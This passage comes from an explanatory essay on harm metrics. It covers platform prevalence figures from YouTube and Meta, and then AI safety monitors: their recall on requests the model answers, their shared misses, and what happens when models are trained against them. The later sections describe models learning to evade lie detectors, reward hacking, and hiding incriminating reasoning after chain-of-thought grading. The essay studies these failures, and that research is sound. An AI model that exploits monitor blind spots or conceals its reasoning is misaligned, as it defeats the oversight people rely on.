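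Other companies use the word prevalence differently. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who work in moderation, says prevalence is normally measured from a random sample of all content on a platform, seen or unseen. That version is closer to the harm rate among approved items. TSPA also warns that counting views works badly for harms such as human trafficking, where offenders try to avoid attention. A fake job advert that reached only twelve people, all of them potential victims, would barely affect a view-based measure.

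### What YouTube and Meta report

YouTube announced its measure in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. In the last quarter of 2020, 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views were of violating videos, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the history, with a 95% confidence interval for each quarter:

| Quarter | Violative View Rate |
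|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| Q2 2018 | 0.26–0.32% |
| Q4 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| Q2 2021 | 0.19–0.21% |
| Q3 2021 | 0.09–0.11% |
| Q4 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

About two-thirds of the fall came in the first half of 2018. YouTube attributes much of the fall to its investment in machine learning, but the rate would also drop if people uploaded fewer violating videos or if YouTube recommended them less often. Changes in method may also have contributed. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, the early figures covered only the last 28 days of each quarter, and differences between reports may not reflect real improvements. The measure excludes spam and live broadcasts.

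To work out how much harm moderation removes, a platform needs to know how many violating views there would have been without it. TSPA describes two ways to estimate this. A platform can forecast how many views the removed content would have received, which is often inaccurate, or rerun its ranking system with moderation ignored, which is expensive. Without such an estimate, nobody can calculate a measure like the residual ratio.

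Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists prevalence separately for each kind of violation. In the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram.

Facebook's figures for violent content show that many things can change the number. The table combines Meta's reports with Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, which covers the first two quarters listed.

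| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes to reviewers' training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the outside world |

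The reported rate roughly tripled in eighteen months. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise largely to a change in how reviewers labelled the sample, so part of the increase may be harm that Meta had previously failed to count. If Meta's explanation for the 2026 rise is right, it reflects the base-rate effect, in which more violent material reaches users because more of it arrives.

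In March 2026, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Meta credits the later fall in the prevalence of nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If similar models also labelled the sample used to measure prevalence, they might have missed some of the same posts that the enforcement models missed.

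### Proactive detection and the harm nobody finds

Platforms also publish a much more flattering number, the share of harmful content they detected themselves. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines its proactive rate as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that the company found before users reported it. YouTube publishes a similar figure for removed videos. In one quarter around the end of 2024, Google counted 9,456,987 removals, and automated systems first flagged 96.5% of them.

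The proactive share leaves out harmful content that nobody finds. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 harmful posts. Its automated systems find and remove 95, it removes five more after user reports, and 900 stay up. The proactive share is 95%, although the platform has removed only 10% of the harmful posts. If users stopped reporting, the share would rise to 100% even if the systems caught nothing more. The proactive share is therefore subject to verification bias, as recall is when an operator learns of misses only from complaints.

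People easily mistake the proactive share for recall. YouTube's published breakdown covers only videos that it removed, but its announcement of the VVR said its automated systems detected 94% of "all violative content on YouTube". The NZ Herald went further and reported that computers detected 94% of problematic videos before anyone had viewed them. YouTube also described the VVR's sampling as a way to learn about violating content that its systems might be missing.

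The proactive share is useful for showing how far a platform depends on users to come across harmful content and report it. But even a fast system can leave users heavily exposed to harmful content. Of the videos YouTube removed in that quarter, 80% had ten views or fewer, while 1.27% had more than 10,000. That 1.27% amounted to about 120,000 videos, with at least 1.2 billion views in total.

According to Ofcom, X, formerly Twitter, once published an estimate of the views that posts received before X removed them, which came to less than 0.1% of all views in the second half of 2021. The estimate leaves out harmful posts that X didn't remove, so a platform that stopped looking for harmful posts would score zero.

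### The review that Google commissioned

Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess how YouTube calculates its violative view rate. For *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) reviewed internal documents and interviewed staff. YouTube gives videos a risk score and sorts views into four groups by score, with a fifth group for videos without a score. It samples the riskier groups more heavily and adjusts the sample sizes every day, using results from the previous 90 days. Human reviewers label thousands of sampled views a day, and YouTube waits 14 days after each quarter ends so that reviewers can correct mistakes.

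Barnett tested the design on an invented population in which 0.2% of views were violating, with 4,000 views sampled a day. Using nine groups instead of five reduced the standard error of the daily estimate only from 0.054 to 0.052 percentage points, and moving the boundaries between groups did not help. Over a quarter, a daily standard error of 0.054 points gives a 95% margin of about 0.011 points, which is consistent with the 0.01 that YouTube reported. Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", and suggested checking whether 90 days of past results was too long a period when rates were changing fast.

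This is good evidence that the sampling works, but Barnett did not evaluate the reviewers' accuracy or the model that produces the risk scores, and had no access to the underlying data or code. Barnett still judges that labelling errors are unlikely to be common, because YouTube trains its reviewers and checks their work. Google acknowledges that its confidence intervals do not account for reviewers' errors.

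If YouTube publishes the rate without correcting it for reviewer errors, its reviewers cannot be wrongly labelling more than about 0.09% of harmless views as violating, since that alone would push the rate above the latest figures in the table. But the low rate doesn't limit how many violations reviewers could be overlooking. If they missed half, the true rate would be double the published one, and the confidence interval would not reflect the error.

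The review's conclusion also understates the VVR by a factor of 18. It gives the rate as about 0.01%, but the review's table gives 0.18% for the latest quarter. The 0.01 is the margin of error.

### What a single percentage hides

A low rate can still mean a large number of violating views. The NZ Herald reported that when YouTube published the rate, it declined to disclose the total number of violating views, arguing that a percentage put the problem in context. Briefly's *YouTube Ad Revenue Hits Record $11.38 Billion in Q4, but Falls Short* cites YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, as saying that the platform's short videos alone average 200 billion views a day. At a rate of 0.08–0.09%, that would be 160 to 180 million violating views a day. This estimate is rough because the rate is from 2024 and covers longer videos too, and because YouTube changed how it counts views of short videos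 in 2025 but kept the old method for its transparency reports.

The percentage of views that contain harmful content is the better guide to the risk in a single view, and it lets a platform compare periods with different amounts of traffic. The total number of those views better reflects how much damage people suffer. An operator of AI agents would also need both figures, because even a harm rate of 0.01% would mean about 100,000 harmful actions among a billion approved ones.

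An average can also hide a small group of people who see a great deal of harm. Suppose a million people each view 1,000 posts a month and prevalence is 0.1%, which makes a million violating views. Everyone might see one violating post, or 10,000 people might see 100 each, a tenth of everything they view, while the other 990,000 see none. Ofcom notes that experts have asked platforms to publish data on this concentration, and that the available figures show little about differences between age groups or countries. Ofcom also cites a proposal for "p99 prevalence", which, as the name suggests, would describe exposure among the most affected 1% of users.

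Publishing prevalence for each country would cost more because it would require more labels. In Barnett's invented population, a day's 4,000 labels would include only about 24 violating views, too few to divide among dozens of countries. TSPA calls prevalence a "premium metric" because it requires careful review of large samples, and that review leads to almost no removals.

A plain view count also treats all violations alike. Ofcom describes a moderator who must choose between a suspected highly abusive post that gets 100 views an hour and a moderately harmful one that gets 10,000. Removing the second would lower prevalence more, even if the first did more damage. Meta's separate figures for each category help only partly, since severity varies within a category.

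### When the company defines harm

Both measures count violations of the company's own rules, so a platform can lower its rate by prohibiting less content. In *YouTube claims it’s getting better at enforcing its own moderation rules*, Kastrenakes presented the falling VVR as a claim about YouTube's enforcement.

Suppose 20 of every 10,000 views break the rules, and the platform drops a rule that accounts for eight of them. Prevalence falls from 0.20% to 0.12%, although users see the same content. If dropping the rule then doubles views of the newly permitted material, 28 of every 10,000 views would break the old rules, but the reported figure would stay at 0.12%.

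Tightening a rule can also raise the measured rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase in the violative view rate (VVR) after YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025. A platform may measure only some of the content its rules prohibit. Meta counts bullying and harassment in its prevalence figure only when a reviewer can recognise the violation without understanding the context more deeply.

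Reviewers need a definition to work from, and written rules are easier to apply consistently than a general notion of harm. Google states that broader rules will raise its figure. When a company makes a major rule change, it could remove much of the ambiguity by labelling part of its sample under both the old and new rules.

Outside groups can also measure harmful content using their own definitions. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) measures the prevalence of misinformation on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The organisation has now taken these measurements in two separate periods, with consistent results. Applying the same definition to every platform, instead of each company's own rules, makes the platforms easier to compare, but the measurements cover only misinformation.

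### Meta's 2025 rule changes

In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on subjects such as gender and sexual identity, ended fact-checking in the US and cut back its automated enforcement. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who justified the changes at the time by writing that the company had been "over-enforcing our rules" and censoring too much trivial content.

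In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published a study of what happened next. Its researchers analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the changes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, and Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) give the counts:

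| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |

A Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). He said Meta could not address the claims because CCDH had not shared the study before publication.

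Both findings could be correct. CCDH counted comments aimed at 100 people, while Meta's prevalence is an average over everything viewed on the platform. Meta says people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. The extra 54,000 abusive comments would be fewer than one in seven million of the pieces produced in six months. Abuse of members of Congress could increase tenfold without visibly changing a global average. Meta also changed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, so content that the old rules banned could have increased even though Meta's figure stayed flat.

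The increase in abusive comments that CCDH found does not necessarily mean that a larger share of comments were abusive, because the total number of comments may also have grown. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* names greater exposure to political content as another possible cause. The study also compares two periods without a control group, and a new administration took office just as the second period began. However, the first period included a presidential election, when abuse of politicians might be expected to be high.

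An AI classifier identified the comments that would break Meta's policies, according to Particle.news' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against U.S. Lawmakers*. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of eight million comments, it would produce about 8,000 false cases, almost as many as the threats in the table. But a steady error rate could not create a fourfold rise by itself unless the number of comments also quadrupled. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that abuse of these politicians increased, and weaker evidence that Meta's changes caused the increase.

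An earlier dispute shows that measurements based on outsiders' definitions can also be disputed. The ADL, a Jewish civil rights organisation, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025 and reported a rise in antisemitic abuse. According to JNS, Meta called the method flawed and said that all but one of the examples would have been allowed even under its earlier rules. If Meta was right, those examples would not have counted towards its prevalence figure before or after the rule changes.

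Meta's main aim was to reduce wrongful removals, and it reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%. Later that year, about one removal in ten worldwide was still a mistake, and in mid-2026 about 91% of Facebook's enforcement decisions and 92% of Instagram's were correct. To judge whether the reduction in mistakes was worthwhile, people would also need to know how much more harmful content users saw. Meta could measure this by mixing sampled views from before and after the changes and having reviewers label them all under the old rules, without knowing which period each came from.

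### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe how they use automated moderation and to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report twice a year and to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language.

People and organisations in the EU sent YouTube 741,820 notices about allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). YouTube processed 221,631 of them, about 30%, without human involvement.

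The Act does not specify which kind of error the rate must cover. A platform could, for example, report how often it reverses automated removals after an appeal. That would help reveal wrongful removals, but not harmful content the systems let through. Some platforms allow users to appeal decisions to leave content up, but someone has to notice and report the content first.

To find out how much harm the systems miss, a regulator would need a labelled sample of the content they let through, but neither article requires platforms to publish one.

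## Catches that add nothing because the model would have refused

If a monitor misses a harmful request to a chatbot, the model may still refuse it, whereas a harmful post that a platform's moderation misses goes straight to users. Blocking a request that the model would have refused prevents no harm, but it raises the monitor's recall as much as any other catch.

### Two conditions for harm

Harm reaches the user only if the model answers harmfully and the monitor passes the exchange:

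P(harm delivered) = P(harmful request) × P(model answers harmfully | harmful request) × P(monitor passes | model answers harmfully)

The last factor is the monitor's miss rate on harmful requests the model answers. The ordinary miss rate covers all harmful requests, so the two rates are equal only if the monitor catches answered and refused requests equally often.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and the model refuses 900 of those and answers the other 100. Monitors E and F both flag 1% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones.

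| | Monitor E | Monitor F |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 900 the model refuses | 810 | 870 |
| Caught, of the 100 the model answers | 90 | 30 |
| Recall on all harmful prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Harm rate among approved prompts | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Harmful answers delivered | 10 | 70 |
| Harmful answers ÷ approved prompts | 0.010% | 0.071% |

Monitors E and F each approve 100 harmful prompts. The model refuses 90 of those that E approves and 30 of those that F approves, so F lets through 70 harmful answers and E lets through 10. Neither recall nor the harm rate among approved prompts shows this difference, because both count harmful prompts that the model refuses.

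### Recall on the requests a model answers

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, published in September 2026, Sripad Karne of Columbia University tested whether real monitors behave like F. The test used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, which a language model reworded so that each existed at three levels of explicitness with the same aim. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted it as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests at the most explicit level, 71 at the middle level and 340 at the least explicit.

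Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts. Four were text guards, which read only the prompt, and two were activation probes. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares Gemma's internal state on a prompt with its average states on known harmful and harmless prompts. The last column below covers 344 requests that Gemma refused at the most explicit level but answered at a less explicit one. The other columns cover the least explicit level.

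| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
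| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The lowest and highest factors both came from text guards, which let through between 153 and 321 of the 344 newly answered requests. AUROC does little to reveal this problem. Both probes have a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard, yet they let through more than 100 more of those requests than it did. A benchmark of very explicit requests would be just as misleading. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each flagged 99% of requests at the most explicit level, but Gemma answered almost none of those.

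The ratio is less useful than the count of requests passed, since a monitor that caught only 10% of both groups would have a perfect ratio of 1. The best result in the table is from gpt-oss-safeguard, whose scores cluster so tightly near the maximum that its verdict changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests. Karne therefore used the majority verdict from three runs.

Two automated graders, judging the answers against the original request, both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests. The ratio also stayed above 1 in each of eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the text guards. Both results are evidence against the explanation that Gemma answered the milder requests and the monitors were right to ignore them. A stronger reason for caution is that the counts overstate the harm from a single attempt at each request, because a request Gemma answered once in eight tries counts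 as much as one it answered every time.

Karne proposes that models and monitors overlook the same requests because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne took requests the model had answered and left their text unchanged, but shifted Qwen3Guard's internal state the way more explicit wording would have. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Karne tried this on only one monitor and considers the result consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

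Some monitors do much better with a looser threshold. At a 10% false alarm rate, WildGuard passed only 39 of the 344 requests, though the four text guards still passed 37% on average. Few operators could accept blocking a tenth of harmless prompts.

### When monitors miss the same things

Operators often add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful items, the pair together will miss only 1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same items.

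Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor did. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair cut the number of requests passed from 153 to 108. But that pair flagged 1.8% of benign prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone passed 116 at that rate. When each pair was limited to flagging 1% of benign prompts in total, none beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' rankings instead did better for one pair, which passed 133. All seven monitors together passed 184.

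Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict, but this overlap explains only part of the disappointing result. On a shared 1% budget, the best pair passed 163 requests, compared with 153 for one monitor. Even with independent errors, the pair would have passed 149. Sharing the budget forced both monitors to use stricter standards for flagging, which cancelled almost all of the gain the second monitor could have brought.

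Some combinations of safeguards share more of their misses than others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. 5.2% of the actions got past both judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

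A monitor's score on its own was a poor guide to what it added. When Yang gave the rules an extra set of patterns for cloud services, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no additional actions that a panel of three judges had missed. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection they were not written for, even though nobody in the test was trying to evade them.

Combining monitors did help in a test by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, who used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With every system set to flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts, averaging the scores of a probe and a small separate classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than two separate classifiers combined. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than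 the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Unlike Karne's monitors, these had all learned from examples of one narrow subject, which may be why combining them helped.

False alarms can overlap too, so a combination of defences can produce fewer of them than it would if their errors were independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a stack of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. When each defence ran separately, 60% of benign test prompts were refused by at least one of them, compared with 81% if their errors had been independent. When all seven ran together, however, they refused 83%, because the defences affected one another.

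### Retraining a guard and what it costs

Karne also tried to fix the problem by retraining Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and testing it on the other 197. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts, so the extra false flags occur on unusual kinds of harmless prompts.

| Training data | Recall, answered requests | False alarms, indirectly worded prompts | False alarms, prompts with alarming words | Recall, 24 other benchmarks |
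|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| The same, with harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, with more harmless requests and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The first version learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Showing the guard harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of that error, but it still flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contained a violent or criminal word. For the last version, Karne added harmless requests with such words and penalised the guard for changing its scores on harmless text. This halved the remaining false alarms, but their rate was still twelve times the original guard's.

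Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding a standard collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the second version's training data, but recall on the 24 other benchmarks fell back to 44%, the same as before any retraining. Those benchmarks test the method better than the main test does, because Karne used the same rewriting procedure to produce the training requests and the main test requests. Without the added harmless prompts, retraining did improve recall on them, but by much less than the rise from 24% to 88%.

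### Monitors compared with the model's own refusals

Researchers can treat a model's refusal as a flag on the prompt and score it as they would a monitor's. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares the refusals of 15 open models with 38 ways of reading their internal activations. Its main test set has 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, nearly all reworded to look like the opposite class. The paper sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, typically 4.5%.

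| Method | Harmful prompts caught (median of 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Classifier that sees only the text | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 43.9% |

At the end of the request, Latent Guard did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. Just before the reply, it did better in 12 and worse in none, but Mishra and colleagues found that by then its score closely followed each model's decision to refuse. They compared pairs of models on prompts that only one of them refused, and the score tended to be higher for the model that refused. A score that measured only the harm in a prompt would have been equally high for both.

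The results agree with Karne's on the central point. When reading just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that a model refused and only 18% of those it answered. The studies differ on the cause. Mishra and colleagues think Karne's account, in which explicit wording drives both detection and refusal, fits monitors that read the end of the request. A monitor that reads just before the reply has a simpler reason to miss the harmful prompts that the model answers, since it is detecting the model's decision whether to refuse.

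A monitor that does no better than the model's refusals can still be useful, because an operator runs it alongside them. Even one that caught only 20% of harmful prompts would be very useful if the model would have answered all of those prompts. The study by Mishra and colleagues can't settle how often monitors catch prompts the model would have answered, because they counted a reply as an answer unless it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. A language model that checked 135 such "answers" to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Karne's labels are better suited to the question, because a language model read every reply, and two people who checked 300 of them found that it tended to count too few as compliant.

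### Scoring what the whole system delivers

The remedy is to run the model and monitor together and count the harmful answers that reach the user. The harm rate among approved items can measure this if each item is a whole exchange and counts as harmful only when the answer gives harmful help. A refused request then counts as harmless. In the invented example, the base rate of harmful exchanges is 0.1%, and the residual ratio is 0.10 for Monitor E and 0.71 for Monitor F.

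*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, as a filter in front of a small Qwen model. Without the filter, Qwen answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful. With the filter, it answered 17. The filter blocked 698 of the harmful prompts, but Qwen would have refused 188 of those anyway, so 510 of the catches changed the outcome. The filter also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3 to 27 out of 250.

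These figures are a counterexample to Karne's. Jev caught about 97% of both the prompts that Qwen answered and those it refused, so ordinary recall would have been a fair guide. The prompts were mostly explicit, and Qwen was a weak model that answered nearly three-quarters of them. Even so, 5 of the 22 harmful prompts that the filter approved went unanswered. Counting only the harmful prompts that Qwen answered lowers the harm rate from 8.9% to 6.9%. The lower figure may still be too high, because not every answer is harmful. In a check of 40 answers that Qwen gave without the filter, 6 were safe.

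Redundant catches can also make the product worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports results for guards and medical chatbots together, and finds that two guards blocked over 98% of harmful queries. But each blocked query received a standard refusal, so the chatbot couldn't write a more helpful one suited to the patient's question. Every such block would count as a success in the recall figure.

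### A score that changes with the model

The main objection to scoring the whole system is that the result changes whenever the model does. A company that sells a monitor to a hundred customers can't quote one figure for all of them, and a developer's score may change after a model update even if the monitor stays the same.

A monitor's measured performance depends on how often the model behind it refuses. Karne repeated the test of text guards with a second model, Qwen3-32B, keeping the guards' thresholds and verdicts the same. Qwen answered 482 of the least explicit requests, compared with 340 for the first model, and Llama Guard 3's ratio fell from 6.4 to 3.4. When *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* repeated its tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily, no attack got through the seven-layer stack and the stack refused every benign prompt, so several comparisons became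 impossible. Refusals also change between versions of a product. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had.

But the danger to users also changes in these cases, so a score that stayed the same would be inaccurate. The ranking of monitors may also be more stable than their scores. The four text guards passed 44% to 93% of newly answered requests with Gemma and 41% to 90% with Qwen, and they ranked in the same order with both. Two models are too few to show that this holds generally.

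Measuring again takes fairly little work. A text guard's verdict on a prompt doesn't depend on the model, so a developer only needs new replies and a judge to label them. With Karne's method, 647 requests would take about 5,200 replies. Remeasuring a probe takes more work, but its developer has to retrain it for each new model anyway.

Ordinary recall is still worth publishing too, because a catch that adds nothing today could matter if an update weakens the model's refusals or an attacker finds a way around them. Training a model against its monitor can also change which harmful answers get through. A guard's seller could therefore report recall on all harmful requests alongside recall on the requests that each of several named models answers. Customers could then use the figure for the model closest to their own until they had measured the whole system.

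## What happens when models are trained or selected against a monitor

A monitor's test results predict how well it will work in use only while the harms that occur there are similar to those in the test set. The monitor's verdicts can change which harms occur. Developers may train the model to avoid flags, or keep fixing the problems the monitor finds and leave the ones it misses. Users may also learn what the monitor lets through.

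### One monitor before and after training

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, some of them harmful. The monitor catches 95% of visible harm but only 5% of hidden harm, and it never raises a false alarm. Developers then train the model with the monitor's verdicts as part of the reward. The table compares two possible results, one where the model produces much more hidden harm and one where it produces less harm overall.

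| | Before training | After: more hidden harm | After: less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harmful outputs | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Hidden harmful outputs | 10 | 300 | 10 |
| Flagged outputs | 95.5 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| Harmful outputs approved | 14.5 | 285.3 | 10.5 |
| Harm rate among approved outputs | 1.6% | 29% | 1.1% |
| Recall on current outputs | 87% | 6.5% | 65% |
| Recall on the old test set | 87% | 87% | 87% |

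(The counts are averages, so some are not whole numbers.)

Flags fall from about 96 to about 20 in both cases, so the number of flags can't tell the developers which result they got. The old test set can't either. Recall is a weighted average of the monitor's catch rates:

recall = share of harm that is visible × 95% + share that is hidden × 5%

Before training, 100 of the 110 harmful outputs were visible, and the monitor's overall catch rate was 87%. In the bad case, only 5 of 305 are visible, and the catch rate is 6.5%. The old test set still has the mix from before training, so the monitor will score 87% on it however much the model changes.

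The harm rate among approved outputs does separate the two cases, rising to 29% in the bad case and falling to 1.1% in the good one. The difference is also easy to find by sampling. A random sample of 50 approved outputs would contain an average of about 15 harmful ones in the bad case and 0.55 in the good case.

The residual ratio is less helpful here because it rises in both cases, from 0.15 to 0.95 in the bad one and to 0.36 in the good one, where users are safer than before. The monitor removes a smaller share of the harm in both, but the ratio doesn't show that there is less harm to remove in the good case.

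### When the verdict is part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely. Penalizing flagged outputs doesn't by itself train a model to produce harm that the monitor misses, since harmless outputs avoid flags too. Such harm becomes more common when it also gets a higher reward than doing the task properly.

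Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case like this. They imitated human raters who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless a lie detector warns them. An honest answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. If the detector has recall *r*, the average lie is worth:

2 × (1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

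When recall is above one-third, a model that lies without regard to the detector gets an average reward below the 1 it would get for telling the truth. The monitor in the worked example has 87% recall, so harmful outputs get an average reward of about −0.6. But visible harm gets −0.85 and hidden harm gets 1.85, so training would favour hidden harm over harmless outputs. The result depends on the monitor's recall on the harm that is hardest to detect, which an average over a test set can conceal.

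Cundy and Gleave's results fit this account. They trained a small Llama model with detectors of varying recall, and the model became overwhelmingly deceptive when recall was below about 70%, well above the one-third given by the simple calculation. With a detector of 57% recall, one model lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, so more than 90% of the approved answers were lies. On the original data, where half the answers were lies, about 30% of the answers approved by the same detector would have been lies.

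Lying was much rarer under other conditions. A model trained with a detector of 95% recall lied in only 8% of its answers. At about 70% recall, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also kept lying rare. Training on a fixed collection of answers instead of the model's own attempts kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of recall. These results come from one collection of invented conversations and small models, so the 70% figure may not apply elsewhere.

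This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. The 2026 paper *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows the underlying selection effect in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. A trait that the reward did not measure became more common if it tended to occur with high reward, and less common if it tended to occur with low reward. If harmful outputs that escape a monitor get higher reward than other outputs, the features they share should spread in the same way.

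Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also found that monitors' test results poorly predicted what happened in training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and ran each experiment ten times on one small model. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a monitor's consistent mistakes but not its random ones. Training against a monitor doesn't always fail. In two other tasks, better-designed monitoring reduced hacking, sometimes to its level before training.

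Companies can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that a new automated check found the company had graded the written reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI tries to avoid this because its earlier experiments showed that a model can learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning while still misbehaving. The company found no clear sign that the grading had made the reasoning less useful to monitors, but did not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

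A monitor can lose accuracy even if its verdicts play no part in training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained small models on three tasks with exploitable scoring. On two of them, a monitor that read the model's reasoning became much less accurate even though its verdict was not part of the reward. Adding the verdict to the reward lowered the monitor's accuracy on all three. On a programming task, hacking fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps and then returned, so a check at step 400 would have been falsely reassuring. As a partial remedy, Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that is informative about the final answer. This kept the monitor accurate on two tasks but helped less on the third, where hacking became less common but did not stop.

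### Three monitors at the University of Washington

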